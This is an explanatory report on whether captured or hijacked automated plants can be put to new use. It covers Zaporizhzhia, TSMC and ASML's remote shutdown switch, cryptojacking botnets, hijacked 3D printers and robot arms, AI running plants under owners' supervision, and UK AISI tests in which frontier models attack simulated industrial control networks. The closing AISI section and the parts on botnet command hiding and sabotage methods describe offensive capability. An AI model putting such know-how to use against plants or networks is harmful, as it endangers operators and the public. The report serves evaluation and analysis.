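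The war caused the shortages of water and electricity, but they would continue after it ended. In November 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence, which has an interest in stressing the plant's troubles, reported that the water level in the cooling pond was 12.27 metres, below the required minimum of 15. In June 2025 the plant and Russia's regulator told the IAEA that no reactor could restart until the problems with cooling water and outside power were both fully resolved.

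Electricity is harder, because a reactor needs a dependable outside supply in case it has to shut down suddenly. Likhachev said in September that the main line was repaired and only needed switching on from territory that Ukraine controls. If so, Russia held the whole plant but still needed Ukraine's cooperation to restart it safely. Otherwise it would have to build and protect new lines to the Russian side.

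The staff shortage is hard to judge. Before the full-scale invasion the plant had 159 licensed specialists, the only people allowed to operate the reactors directly. Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that owns the plant, says 22 are left, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026). Grossi called the staffing adequate "considering it is in cold shutdown", so we can infer little from his assessment about whether the same people could run six reactors at power. Energoatom may also be counting only people with Ukrainian licences, which would leave out any operators Russia has brought in or authorised.

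Force has been a poor way to keep the staff. Energoatom says that Russians pressed employees to sign contracts with Rosatom, sometimes violently, and that at least one man was beaten to death in a police station after he refused to cooperate. The Ukrainian organisation Truth Hounds counts at least 78 power plant workers illegally detained and abused. Workers cannot run the plant while they are detained, and colleagues who hear of such cases have a strong reason to leave.

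Missing knowledge probably matters least. Rosatom operates reactors of the same Soviet-designed type in Russia, so it knows far more about Zaporizhzhia than most occupiers would know about a captured factory. But some of the knowledge is specific to particular reactors. Even experienced control-room operators, who used to be licensed either for units 1 to 4 or for units 5 and 6, needed extra simulator training before the plant authorised them for all six, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

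Zaporizhzhia is therefore good evidence that seizing a plant does not give control of everything it needs. It is weak evidence about knowledge and staffing, because the war would have kept the reactors shut anyway. If the fighting stopped and Rosatom soon restarted a reactor with its current staff, that would show staffing was a minor obstacle.

### Six months of output under occupation

Zaporizhzhia kept generating electricity for about six months after its capture. This is the best-documented evidence here that a seized plant can still be useful to whoever seizes it. Russian specialists took over the management only in October, after generation had stopped, so the old management was still in place while the plant produced electricity. To keep it running, the soldiers had to leave the operators at their desks and let supplies in, but they did not need to understand a reactor.

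When a factory is sold, production can carry on the next morning because the staff stay and deliveries continue. The less a seizure disturbs either, the more it resembles a sale. The argument that an automated plant is easier to sabotage than to put to new use therefore should not depend on a change of control stopping the plant by itself.

The six months are a weaker example of captors putting a seized plant to use, because the plant went on serving its old customers under armed guard. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia has been trying since 2022 to restart the plant and connect it to its own grid, which suggests that Russia received little or none of the electricity generated in those months.

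### Mark Liu's warning

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes chips that other companies design. Taiwan produces around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, so people have asked whether China might invade partly to get TSMC's factories. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* on 31 July 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate.

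His reason was that a factory depends on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and software that diagnoses faults. As Data Center Dynamics' *TSMC chairman on Chinese invasion of Taiwan* points out, TSMC could not run the factories without its suppliers even if it were willing to work for an invader.

Liu knew these factories as well as anyone, but he was also trying to discourage an invasion. He told CNN that an interruption would cause economic turmoil in China too, so that people would "think twice". Taiwan's government had the same motive. A US Army journal had suggested destroying the factories in a war, but Taiwan's National Security Bureau argued that this was unnecessary because China could not run them without foreign equipment and ultra-pure materials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Security Bureau*. The argument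 is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

### How soon a chip factory would miss its suppliers

Making a chip takes hundreds of precise steps on a silicon disk called a wafer. In some of the most demanding steps, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the smallest patterns. Each machine is about the size of a bus and costs more than €200 million, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts. Bloomberg did not specify how many days or weeks that would take (TechCentral republished the full article). Yadav and Reason write in *Evaluating Taiwan's Tactics*, a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, that the machines might not work effectively for even a day without someone managing them, but they give no source for that.

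| Input | When a seized factory would feel its absence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People tending the EUV machines | Perhaps within a day | Yadav and Reason, unsourced |
| Spare parts from ASML | "Quickly", after the next part wears out | Anonymous sources in Bloomberg |
| Diagnostic software and foreign engineers | At the first fault the local staff cannot trace | Inference from Liu's account |
| Chemicals and other materials | When the stock on site runs out | Inference; the stocks are not public |
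| New machines | Later, as the factory falls behind its competitors | Taiwan's National Security Bureau |

A factory can run normally only until its first essential input runs out. Suppose a wafer takes 12 weeks to process, and a captured chip factory has three weeks' supply of one chemical and a year's supply of everything else. If every stage uses that chemical, the occupier can finish only the wafers within three weeks of completion. The occupier gets three weeks of normal output, and the remaining wafers are left half-made. If only the early stages use the chemical, wafers already past those stages can also be finished, so the occupier gets more chips.

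These numbers are invented, but they show how a seized factory could become "non-operable", in Liu's word, within weeks and still leave an occupier with some chips. Those chips would be the ones TSMC's customers had already ordered. Making a new design would also require new photomasks, the patterned plates used to print each layer.

### A switch that only turns things off

Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) reports that ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the EUV machines, and that ASML reassured officials about this when the Dutch government raised the threat of an invasion. The machines need regular servicing and updates, and as part of that service ASML can force a shutdown remotely. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, so nobody has confirmed the details publicly.

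No report describes a corresponding way to run the factory remotely. ASML built the printing machines and can reach their software, but it still could not make a chip that way, because somebody has to supply the wafers and chemicals, keep the other machines working and repair whatever breaks. ASML also says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data. TSMC knows how to make the chips and ASML knows its machines best, so even these close partners cannot easily replace each other. However, one command from ASML would be enough to halt production, because it would stop the printing and the wafers cannot skip that step.

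An occupier could try to defeat the switch by disconnecting the machines before ASML sent the command. This would work only if disconnected machines keep running, which the published reports don't cover. Disconnecting them would also cut off the updates and remote diagnosis that Liu says the factory needs.

The switch is also weak evidence against Liu's claim, because governments would have little reason to care whether ASML could turn off the machines if a captured factory were certain to fail within days. Bloomberg reported that US officials had privately raised concerns with the Dutch and the Taiwanese about what would happen after an attack. They seem to have thought the factories might be worth something to China.

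### How an occupier might keep the factories going

TSMC depends less on ASML than Liu's statement suggests. Under joint service contracts, engineers at some of ASML's customers do part of the routine maintenance. An occupier who kept those engineers could also strip some machines for parts to keep others running longer, though output would fall.

China also has experience working around missing equipment. The Netherlands does not allow ASML to sell it EUV machines, but in 2023 the Chinese company Huawei produced a smartphone to rival the iPhone, with chips made on older ASML machines and American tools. Older factories in Taiwan that don't use EUV would be less exposed to ASML's switch, though they would still need parts and chemicals.

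Foreign suppliers might not stay away, either. Yadav and Reason expect sanctions after an invasion but doubt that governments could keep them up, because sanctions would hurt everyone involved. Suppliers might return once their own countries began to run short of chips. In that case, the occupier could wait for them instead of replacing the supply chain.

According to Yadav and Reason, China could redirect the factories to its own purposes only if skilled people at TSMC and ASML were available and willing, and key inputs kept arriving. They consider an evacuation of key engineers unlikely, partly because Taiwan would have to identify the irreplaceable ones in advance. Many of the staff might therefore still be in Taiwan after an invasion, just as many of Zaporizhzhia's staff stayed after the plant was captured.

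An occupier could make engineers come to work more easily than it could make them cooperate, because guards can see who is there but would struggle to tell whether a bad batch was an accident. Yadav and Reason think subtle sabotage is a more credible way to deny China the factories than blowing them up. Their example is photomasks, which take delicate work with electron beams, lasers and chemicals to make. A flaw in a mask can spoil many wafers before anyone finds it. The occupier would need someone who could check the engineers' work, and most people who can do that already work for TSMC.

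## Hijacked machines that did work for the intruder: computers, 3D printers and robot arms

Criminals break into ordinary computers and use them to mine cryptocurrency, and their success is the strongest evidence against the claim that automated equipment is easier to sabotage than to put to new use. The intruder doesn't need engineers, because the computer already has power and a network connection and will run whatever program the intruder installs. An army that captured a chip factory would need engineers and couldn't check their work.

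### Mining on other people's computers

Computers mine new units of a cryptocurrency by solving mathematical puzzles, which takes a lot of electricity. In illicit mining, or cryptojacking, the victim pays for the electricity. According to Akamai's *What Is Cryptojacking?*, the intruder gets a mining program onto the victim's machine, and the program connects to a mining pool, which combines the work of many computers. The coins arrive automatically in the intruder's digital wallet. Many of these mining programs produce Monero, a currency that ordinary processors can mine and that hides who paid whom.

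The security firm GreyNoise estimated that cases rose by about 20 per cent during 2025, according to *Crypto-miners are quietly colonising computers*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times. A researcher quoted there says intruders often take over a badly configured corporate computer within an hour.

A botnet, a network of hijacked machines that take orders from one operator, has infected more than 3,400 servers since April 2026, mostly in the US and Western Europe. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) reports that most victims appear to be running AI services with known flaws, and others use a program that converts documents to PDF. The malware works out its control server's address from four words in a poem on the code-sharing site GitHub. The operator has edited the poem 11 times, and each time the infected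 machines have automatically switched to a new control server. The infected machines also search for further victims to add to the botnet.

Making a different product is usually the hardest thing to do with a hijacked plant. With a server, it can take one program to switch from converting documents to mining cryptocurrency. The Hindustan Times article describes installing a miner as less challenging than stealing data or holding it hostage. Crashing the server might be just as easy, but the access needed to stop these machines is also enough to use them.

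The intruder gains far less than the victim loses. Sysdig, a cloud security company, estimated in 2022 that every dollar of illicitly mined cryptocurrency cost victims $53 in computing. A Nebraska man who was sentenced to a year in prison had a much better ratio, mining nearly $1 million in tokens and leaving others with more than $3.5 million in cloud-computing fees. Miners can ignore the waste because they don't pay for the inputs, whereas a factory that wasted 98 per cent of its inputs would soon close.

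### A miner in a waterworks

In January 2018 the security company Radiflow connected its monitoring product to the network of a European water utility. Within hours it flagged unusual traffic, which was going to a Monero mining pool. The mining software was running on the utility's SCADA servers. Radiflow watched the controller for a day and saw no attempt to send it commands or change its configuration, according to its *Detection of a Crypto-Mining Malware Attack at a Water Utility* (2018). eWeek's *Water Utility in Europe Hit by Cryptocurrency Malware Mining Attack* (2018) called this the first public discovery of an illicit miner affecting industrial control systems.

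The intruder left the water process alone, but mining took so much processing power that the monitoring software reacted slowly. Mining also accounted for about 40 per cent of the network's traffic. Operators who see a reading late may respond to it late, so even an intruder with no interest in sabotage can make a plant less safe.

Akamai's *Cryptominers' Anatomy* describes the typical miner as noisy and untargeted, so the intruder may not have known that the servers belonged to a waterworks. The case therefore doesn't show that anyone chose mining over tampering with the water. Radiflow was also advertising its product, and a day's observation can't show what happened earlier. But the servers could mine coins because they were ordinary computers, whereas the pumps they controlled could only move water.

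Cryptocurrency-mining software still turns up on industrial computers. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q2 2026* (2026) reports that in that quarter Kaspersky blocked Windows mining programs on 0.48 per cent of the industrial computers it covers, and miners that run in a web browser on 0.14 per cent. Both figures had fallen since the previous quarter, but the first was still three times the figure for ransomware. Because they count only miners that Kaspersky blocked, they don't measure how many earned anything.

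### Five conditions for productive hijacking

Illicit cryptocurrency mining is easy because it meets five conditions at once. First, computers are general-purpose, so mining software that works at a university also works at a waterworks, and the intruder has to learn only one process. Second, the owner supplies the electricity and the processor. Third, the product leaves over the network, so nothing has to be shipped. Fourth, nobody has to refit the machine or clear out the previous job. Fifth, the change is hard to see. The bills go up and the machine gets slower, but it usually keeps doing its old work, so the owner may have no reason to look.

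These conditions also let an intruder benefit despite failing on most machines. Someone who tried 340,000 servers and got into only one in a hundred would still have 3,400 working machines, and a mining pool would add their small contributions together. Batches of glue can't be pooled this way, because fifty half-finished ones don't make a finished one.

| Condition | Server used for mining | Desktop 3D printer | Industrial robot arm |
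|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose machine | Yes | Yes, within its size and materials | Yes, within its reach and the tool fitted to it |
| Inputs already present | Yes | If the owner left plastic loaded | Only the parts that the line already supplies |
| Product leaves over the network | Yes | No | No |
| No physical set-up | Yes | Only if the last print is off the plate | Seldom, for a new product |
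| Little visible change | Usually | No: noise, used plastic and an object | No: movement, and missing or altered parts |

Among large automated sites, a data centre comes closest to meeting all five conditions. *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet* (The Hacker News, 2025) describes attackers who turned clusters of Nvidia processors running an AI framework into a self-spreading cryptocurrency-mining botnet. *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* (Tom's Hardware) reports that exposed AI services attract intruders partly because they may give access to such processors. But the owner still pays for power and cooling, replaces failed parts, and can end the intruder's use by wiping the machines.

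### 3D printers

A desktop 3D printer builds an object from thin layers of melted plastic, following instructions in a file. Given a new file, it makes a different object, so it is more like a computer than most factory machines are. According to Bitdefender, a security consultant found more than 3,700 of these printers online that anyone could use without a password. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks internet threats, pointed out that a stranger could send such a printer a file and have it print the object.

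Something like this happened by accident in August 2021, when a configuration mistake at The Spaghetti Detective, a service for monitoring printers remotely, let some customers link to each other's machines for about eight hours. The Spaghetti Detective (2021) counted 73 affected users and reported that one had started a print on a stranger's printer. According to Vumetric's *Cloud load balancer snafu leads to 3D printer user printing* (2021), the print was a message warning the owner that the service was not secure. This worked for the sender because the object was meant for the printer's owner. Someone who wanted an object for themselves, such as a phone case, would have had to collect it from the printer.

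Another obstacle to using a hijacked 3D printer is that someone has to clear the finished object off the plate before the next job, which a server doesn't require. After an outage at the printer maker Bambu Lab, a backlog of old commands went out at once and started printers while their owners slept. Government Technology's *Why did a bunch of 3D printers randomly start printing* explains that some were damaged when they began a new print on top of a finished one.

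The best-known experiment with a hijacked printer was a test of sabotage. In *dr0wned*, Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2016) played both an attacker and a hobbyist who prints replacement propellers for a drone. As the attacker, they got into the hobbyist's computer, copied the propeller's design file and replaced it with a weakened version that looked the same from outside.

The researchers got into the computer through a known flaw in common software, but they had to experiment to design the weakness. They judged that an average attacker couldn't calculate the stresses in a propeller, so they assumed that the attacker owned the same model of printer and drone and tested one version after another. Their first idea had no real effect, and some later versions broke too soon, within seconds. In the test flight, the chosen propeller survived a fast climb and three more cycles of climbing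 and descending, then broke on the next ascent after 1 minute 43 seconds. The drone fell, and the crash destroyed a motor and the camera.

This result doesn't fit a simple version of the asymmetry, because the printer did make a new product to the attacker's design. The attacker got the missing materials and labour by deceiving the victim, who supplied the plastic, took the finished part off the plate and fitted it to the drone without knowing that anything had changed. But this worked only because the attacker wanted the victim to have the part, and because the victim was already planning to print a propeller.

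The attacker also needed a printer to prepare the sabotage. The model in the study cost about $1,250, and anyone who owns one can print a propeller without hijacking anything. An intruder who wants something from somebody else's printer will usually do better to steal the design, because a printed object can't be sent over the network. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) sorts attacks by aims that include piracy, counterfeiting, sabotage and the theft of designs, but it has no separate category for using the victim's machine to make goods for the attacker.

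### Robot arms

A robot arm is a programmable machine with several joints and a tool, such as a gripper or welder, at the end. For *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues tested an ABB arm in a set-up that cost about $75,000. Starting from a network connection and without a valid password, they completely took over the arm's controller.

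They then altered one of the values that govern the arm's motion, which made it stray from its path by less than two millimetres. That can be enough to ruin a part in precise work. They also changed the operator's display to show that the motors were off when they were on, which could lead a person to step within reach of a live robot. For the most destructive attack, they prepared false calibration data but never started the arm. The evidence that the data would damage the arm is the opinion of a technician who normally ran it and looked at the files.

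Quarta and colleagues gave four examples of what an attacker might want: faulty products, physical damage, a halt in production, or stolen data. They didn't claim the list was complete, but none of the examples involves the attacker making goods. They also excluded control of the wider manufacturing process, because it involves other control systems and parts that differ from one site to the next.

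An intruder with a hijacked arm lacks those other parts. Software can make an arm move, as AI models did in a 2026 test, but a welding robot can weld only the pieces that the line brings to it. A different product may need another tool, new clamps and different pieces, which someone has to fit or load by hand. An arm that already packs finished goods could perhaps put some in the wrong box, but someone would still have to carry the box out.

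Later work confirms that access can be easy. In *Can ROS be used securely in industry?*, Mayoral-Vilches, Pinzger and colleagues (2020) attacked a mock industrial site that used ROS, a widely used set of software for robots. With three of their four groups of attacks, they could take control of most of the robots at will, although they failed to compromise some devices. The prototype in *Industrial robot ransomware* (2019), which locks a robot arm so that its owner can't use it, is a more plausible way to make money from such access.

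There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone hijacking a 3D printer or robot arm and getting an object they wanted. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because an owner who found a strange piece of plastic on the printer might just throw it away, and few people have had a reason to try. Quarta and colleagues found used arms on open sale for about $13,000 to $35,500, and an intruder able to break into a factory's network could probably find an easier way to earn that much than using its robots.

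Factory workers have long made things for themselves on their employers' machines. They can do this without any hacking skill because they are in the building, know the equipment and can carry the object home.

### Ordering the part instead

Someone who wants an object made can also order it from a 3D-printing service. As Belikovetsky and colleagues describe it, the customer sends a design file, and the company prints the part, removes any supports, finishes and tests it where necessary, and ships it. A directory listed 851 such companies in May 2016. For a fee, the service provides the materials, machines, labour and delivery that a hijacker lacks.

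An intruder can raise money through the easy kind of hijacking, mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Like a ransomware gang, the intruder can then spend the proceeds on goods, so access to computers can lead to a physical product if a manufacturer agrees to make it.

An intruder might find it easier to take over a customer's account with a printing service than to take over the service's printers, since the account comes with a payment method and a history of ordinary orders. Cryptojackers have done something similar in computing. They guessed a password and ran mining software on servers rented by USAID, the American aid agency, at a cost of nearly $500,000. The company that owned the servers kept them running, as it would for any customer.

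Ordering goods has limits that mining cryptocurrency doesn't. A printing service will make a bracket or a propeller, but a new chip or a chemical needs a specialised manufacturer, which may ask who the customer is and what the product is for. The company sees the design and can refuse to make it, and if it discovers that the account was stolen, it can cancel the job before anything ships. With a false identity, an intruder may get a company to accept an order it would otherwise refuse, but someone still has to collect the parcel.

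## AI running plants with the owner's consent

When a plant's owner installs an AI system, the system gets machines, materials and workers without having to take them over, as a customer of a 3D-printing service does. The owner also gives it time to practise. Trials of such systems show how much of the difficulty of running a plant remains when nobody is trying to keep the AI out.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

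From 17 January to 21 February 2022, an AI system controlled two valves on one distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Yokogawa, the control-system company that supplied it, announced this as the first time AI had run a chemical plant for 35 days (Yokogawa 2022). The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid inside has to stay near a set level. Rain or snow could disturb that level too suddenly for the ordinary controllers to correct, so operators at JSR, the plant's owner, had been setting the valves by hand.

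The AI used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. It practised on a simulator based on the plant's design data. A professor who helped develop the algorithm credits its reliability to the knowledge of process control that people built into the scoring rule. Engineers then checked the AI's choices against past records and live readings, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied. For a time, operators typed the AI's suggested settings into the control system themselves. The companies let the AI move the valves directly only after these steps, with the plant's interlocks in place and a plan for malfunctions. The project took 18 months.

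The butadiene met its specification and JSR shipped it. Yokogawa reports that people basically only had to watch. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls that, at first, operators called several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had never considered.

The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the AI in March 2023 and has used it since. The AI keeps the liquid within about 5 per cent of the target level, though staff would like 2 per cent. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI uses 40 per cent less steam than manual control, and cites as a strength that the same model kept working after maintenance crews modified the plant. The later account describes a new version that Yokogawa introduced after the spring 2022 shutdown, using data from the plant. The two accounts may refer to different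 shutdowns, but if they refer to the same one, people had to retune the AI when the plant changed.

All these figures come from the seller and a satisfied customer. The customer would have lost money on bad butadiene, so its decision to keep the system is the best evidence that the system works.

Yokogawa has since installed the same algorithm at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, again after training on a simulator, to control the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas. In initial results, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). A detailed evaluation was still under way. At both sites the AI improved a process that already worked, and the plant kept making the same products.

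### Faults in a simulated plant

Unlike a controller trained on one column, a language model is trained on text about many kinds of equipment and can also follow alarms and procedures written for people. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) used a language model in place of PID, the standard formula for control loops, and it performed about as well. That is a weak reason to use one, because PID dates from 1922 and runs on cheap controllers. A language model would be more useful for deciding what to do when something breaks. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that this still depends heavily on operators, and they suggest that the model propose a response and separate software check it before any equipment moves.

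In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested three language models on a simulated plant that makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour. They ran 20 scenarios, each with one or more faults. With no AI to respond, the plant stopped in 18 of them, at a notional loss of $399,000. When any of the models responded, with a check on its proposals, the plant stopped in five to eight scenarios and the loss fell by more than half.

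The choice of check mattered a good deal for the smallest model. The plant stopped 13 times with no check, seven times when fixed rules rejected unsuitable actions, and 15 times when a language model judged the proposed actions.

Eighteen stops is an easy baseline to beat, since a human operator would also have responded to a failed pump. One of the checks used an exact simulation of the plant, something no real owner has. But all four models were small for 2026, so the results may understate what a better one could do. None of them could override the plant's 11 safety functions.

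In four scenarios the condenser, which cools vapour back into liquid, lost its cooling. None of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated would have kept the plant running. A combination of actions might have, but even a better operator could not have repaired the condenser from the same screen.

### Programs for controllers

Someone who wants a plant to do a new job usually has to reprogram its controllers. ABB, another control-system company, has built a tool that turns written requirements into control logic under an engineer's supervision. ABB's own study, *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), reports that the tool got 98.6 per cent of the connections right in 65 test cases and could save about 95 per cent of the labour. But people supply most of the process knowledge before the tool starts. The requirements already specify, for instance, that acid may flow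 only while the reactor is between 20 and 90 per cent full, and the tool assembles the logic from blocks that ABB has already tested.

An accuracy of 98.6 per cent still leaves a lot to check. One diagram in the study has 32 connections. If each were right with probability 0.986, independently of the others, the whole diagram would be right with probability

0.986³² ≈ 0.64

Errors probably cluster, in which case more diagrams would be perfect, but an engineer would still have to look at every one.

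Language models score lower on tests that run the programs they write. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models to program simulated conveyors, lifts and grippers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 per cent of the easy cases and 24.5 per cent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. It broke a safety rule in about a third of the hard runs that moved goods and in nearly two-thirds of the hard runs that positioned machinery. One example program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift, which leaves the part behind if the gripper is slow.

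AI models also do worse on longer programs. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that 84 per cent of AI-written programs compiled into code a controller can run, but only 72 per cent behaved correctly. When the models worked without extra help, the share that behaved correctly was 87 per cent for tasks of up to 20 lines and 49 per cent for those over 80. The errors were easy to miss. Of 157 faulty programs, 98 ended with the right outputs after giving wrong ones along the way, and in a plant a valve that opens briefly at the wrong moment can do harm.

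Letting a model make more attempts helps somewhat. Chen and colleagues raised the success rate from 75 to 83 per cent by generating several programs, repairing those that didn't compile and choosing between them with model-written tests. Kim and colleagues, however, found no consistent gain from four such workflows. One was adapted from LLM4PLC, which had earlier raised pass rates from 47 to 72 per cent on a real manufacturing testbed, according to *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). The adapted version, using GPT-5.5, completed none of the hard positioning tasks, while GPT-5.5 alone completed 23 per cent.

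In another workflow, a program that could never finish passed its AI-written checks because they contained the same mistake. The program was supposed to hand a part to a receiver, but it waited for confirmation that the part had arrived before letting go, and the receiver could only confirm after the release. Running the program against the equipment exposed the mistake at once.

In the main comparison, Kim and colleagues gave each model one attempt per program and no feedback, which is harsher than ordinary engineering. They also have not compared their simulator with physical equipment, so the scores could be too high or too low.

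### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

The nearest thing to a new product came from a Boston laboratory where Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, runs robots that dispense liquids, move plates and measure the results. OpenAI connected the robots to its GPT-5 model and gave the model the goal of making a protein more cheaply. The protein was made by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells and has a recipe with dozens of interacting ingredients.

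Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report that GPT-5 designed 29,527 mixtures over six months. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent below the previous record of $698. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives a total of more than 36,000 reactions. Ginkgo now sells the improved mixture, according to ManufacturingTomorrow's *Ginkgo Bioworks' Autonomous Laboratory Driven by OpenAI's GPT-5 Achieves 40% Improvement*. The recipe was new, but the protein was a standard test protein that glows green.

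Besides loading the robots, people adjusted the experiments. GPT-5 noted that repeat tests of the same mixture varied by over 40 per cent, so Ginkgo's staff diluted some ingredients and reformulated others that were coming out of solution. They bought chemicals that GPT-5 suggested, though most of the enzymes it suggested were not on sale. Partway through, they also switched to a different DNA template and improved the cell extract.

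That last change makes the 40 per cent hard to interpret. Costs fell sharply in the next round, but in that round GPT-5 also gained internet access, analysis software and the paper that described the previous record. Extract and DNA make up over 90 per cent of the earlier recipe's cost, so better extract could account for part of the gain. Smith and colleagues took the old recipe's figures from its published paper, and a comparison using the same extract would have been more convincing. The $422 figure also comes from small tubes that staff ran by hand to retest promising mixtures. The same mixture yielded about a tenth as much protein in the robots' plates, although another mixture did nearly three times as well there as the old recipe.

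Before GPT-5 had seen the record-holding paper, it independently proposed several of the cheap ingredients that the record depended on.

### What people supplied

| Case | Supplied by people | Limits and approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | Design data, simulator, scoring rule, feedstock, maintenance | Interlocks, review by veteran operators, staff able to stop the AI | Same product, steadier and with less steam |
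| Fadhili gas unit | Simulator and a working plant | Existing safety functions, introduction in three phases | Same process, fewer inputs; evaluation unfinished |
| Simulated acetone plant | The plant model, procedures, spare pumps | Safety functions off limits, checks on proposals | Same product, fewer stops |
| Controller programs | Written requirements, and tested blocks at ABB | An engineer's supervision at ABB; simulated trials elsewhere | New programs, often wrong on hard tasks |
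| Protein laboratory | Robots, ingredients, loading, troubleshooting | Software that rejected impossible designs | New recipe for a known protein |

These cases may show that AI is acquiring the process knowledge that production needs. At Yokkaichi, AI handles two valves together better than the operators could, and the staff say they have learned from watching it. In Boston, AI found mixtures that nobody had published. An intruder usually lacks this kind of unwritten knowledge.

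The AI got this knowledge by being allowed to fail. Each mixture in Boston was 20 millionths of a litre, so thousands of bad ones wasted little material. A distillation column can't fail thousands of times, so Yokogawa had its AI learn by trial and error in a simulator, and the company needed the owner's design data to build it. An intruder without a simulator would have to learn on the plant itself.

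Newer models may need less practice, but they are still unreliable at planning laboratory work. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests models on designing procedures for copying DNA, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had pass rates of about 17 to 44 per cent, depending on the effort setting and the measure.

The other reading is that knowledge was only one constraint, and that materials, tooling and maintenance are still constraints. GPT-5 identified the enzymes it needed but couldn't get them. The acetone plant with no cooling needed a repair. At Yokkaichi, the AI controlled two valves, and it could not have used them to carry out the maintenance shutdown that the column went through in its first year.

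This reading fits the cases better, but they support it less strongly than they seem to. The owners already had crews and no reason to try running without them, so the trials show that the AI relied on people but not how hard those people would be to replace. Ginkgo's robots had already taken over most of the liquid handling. An automated laboratory also meets more of the conditions for easy hijacking than a chemical plant does, because its owner built it to run different jobs and its most valuable product, a recipe, can be sent out as data.

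Lack of process knowledge will probably be the first constraint to weaken, because better software and simulators can supply that knowledge. How long the other constraints last depends more on whether robots can unbolt a failed pump or fetch a drum of feedstock, and a language model's skill with recipes is poor evidence of whether they can.

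## AI systems tested and used against industrial controls

An AI system working against a plant's owner gets no simulator, design data or helpful staff, and it must break in before it can affect anything. The best-known tests of such attacks come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, often before release. AISI builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and has models attack them.

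### The Cooling Tower simulation

Cooling Tower, one of AISI's ranges, simulates a seven-step attack that goes through IT systems before reaching an industrial control system. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on this range, and the model could not finish the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck on the IT sections, so its failure did not necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking OT. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed on the IT steps.

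In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also finished AISI's other range, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the April version.

With three successes in ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI's post does not say whether the other seven attempts failed in the office part or the industrial part. But the three complete runs show that a general-purpose model can complete the industrial steps as AISI built them.

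AISI made the setting easy in several ways. The networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. No operators are watching, as they were at the smaller Polish heat and power plant, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts. But AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and it expects that models would do better with more.

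### Later models

AISI appears not to have published a Cooling Tower score for any later model. Its newest results come from a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the well-protected network of a company doing sensitive commercial research and contains no industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may come from a single fast run.

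AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling", but several conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, the network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He expects models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027.

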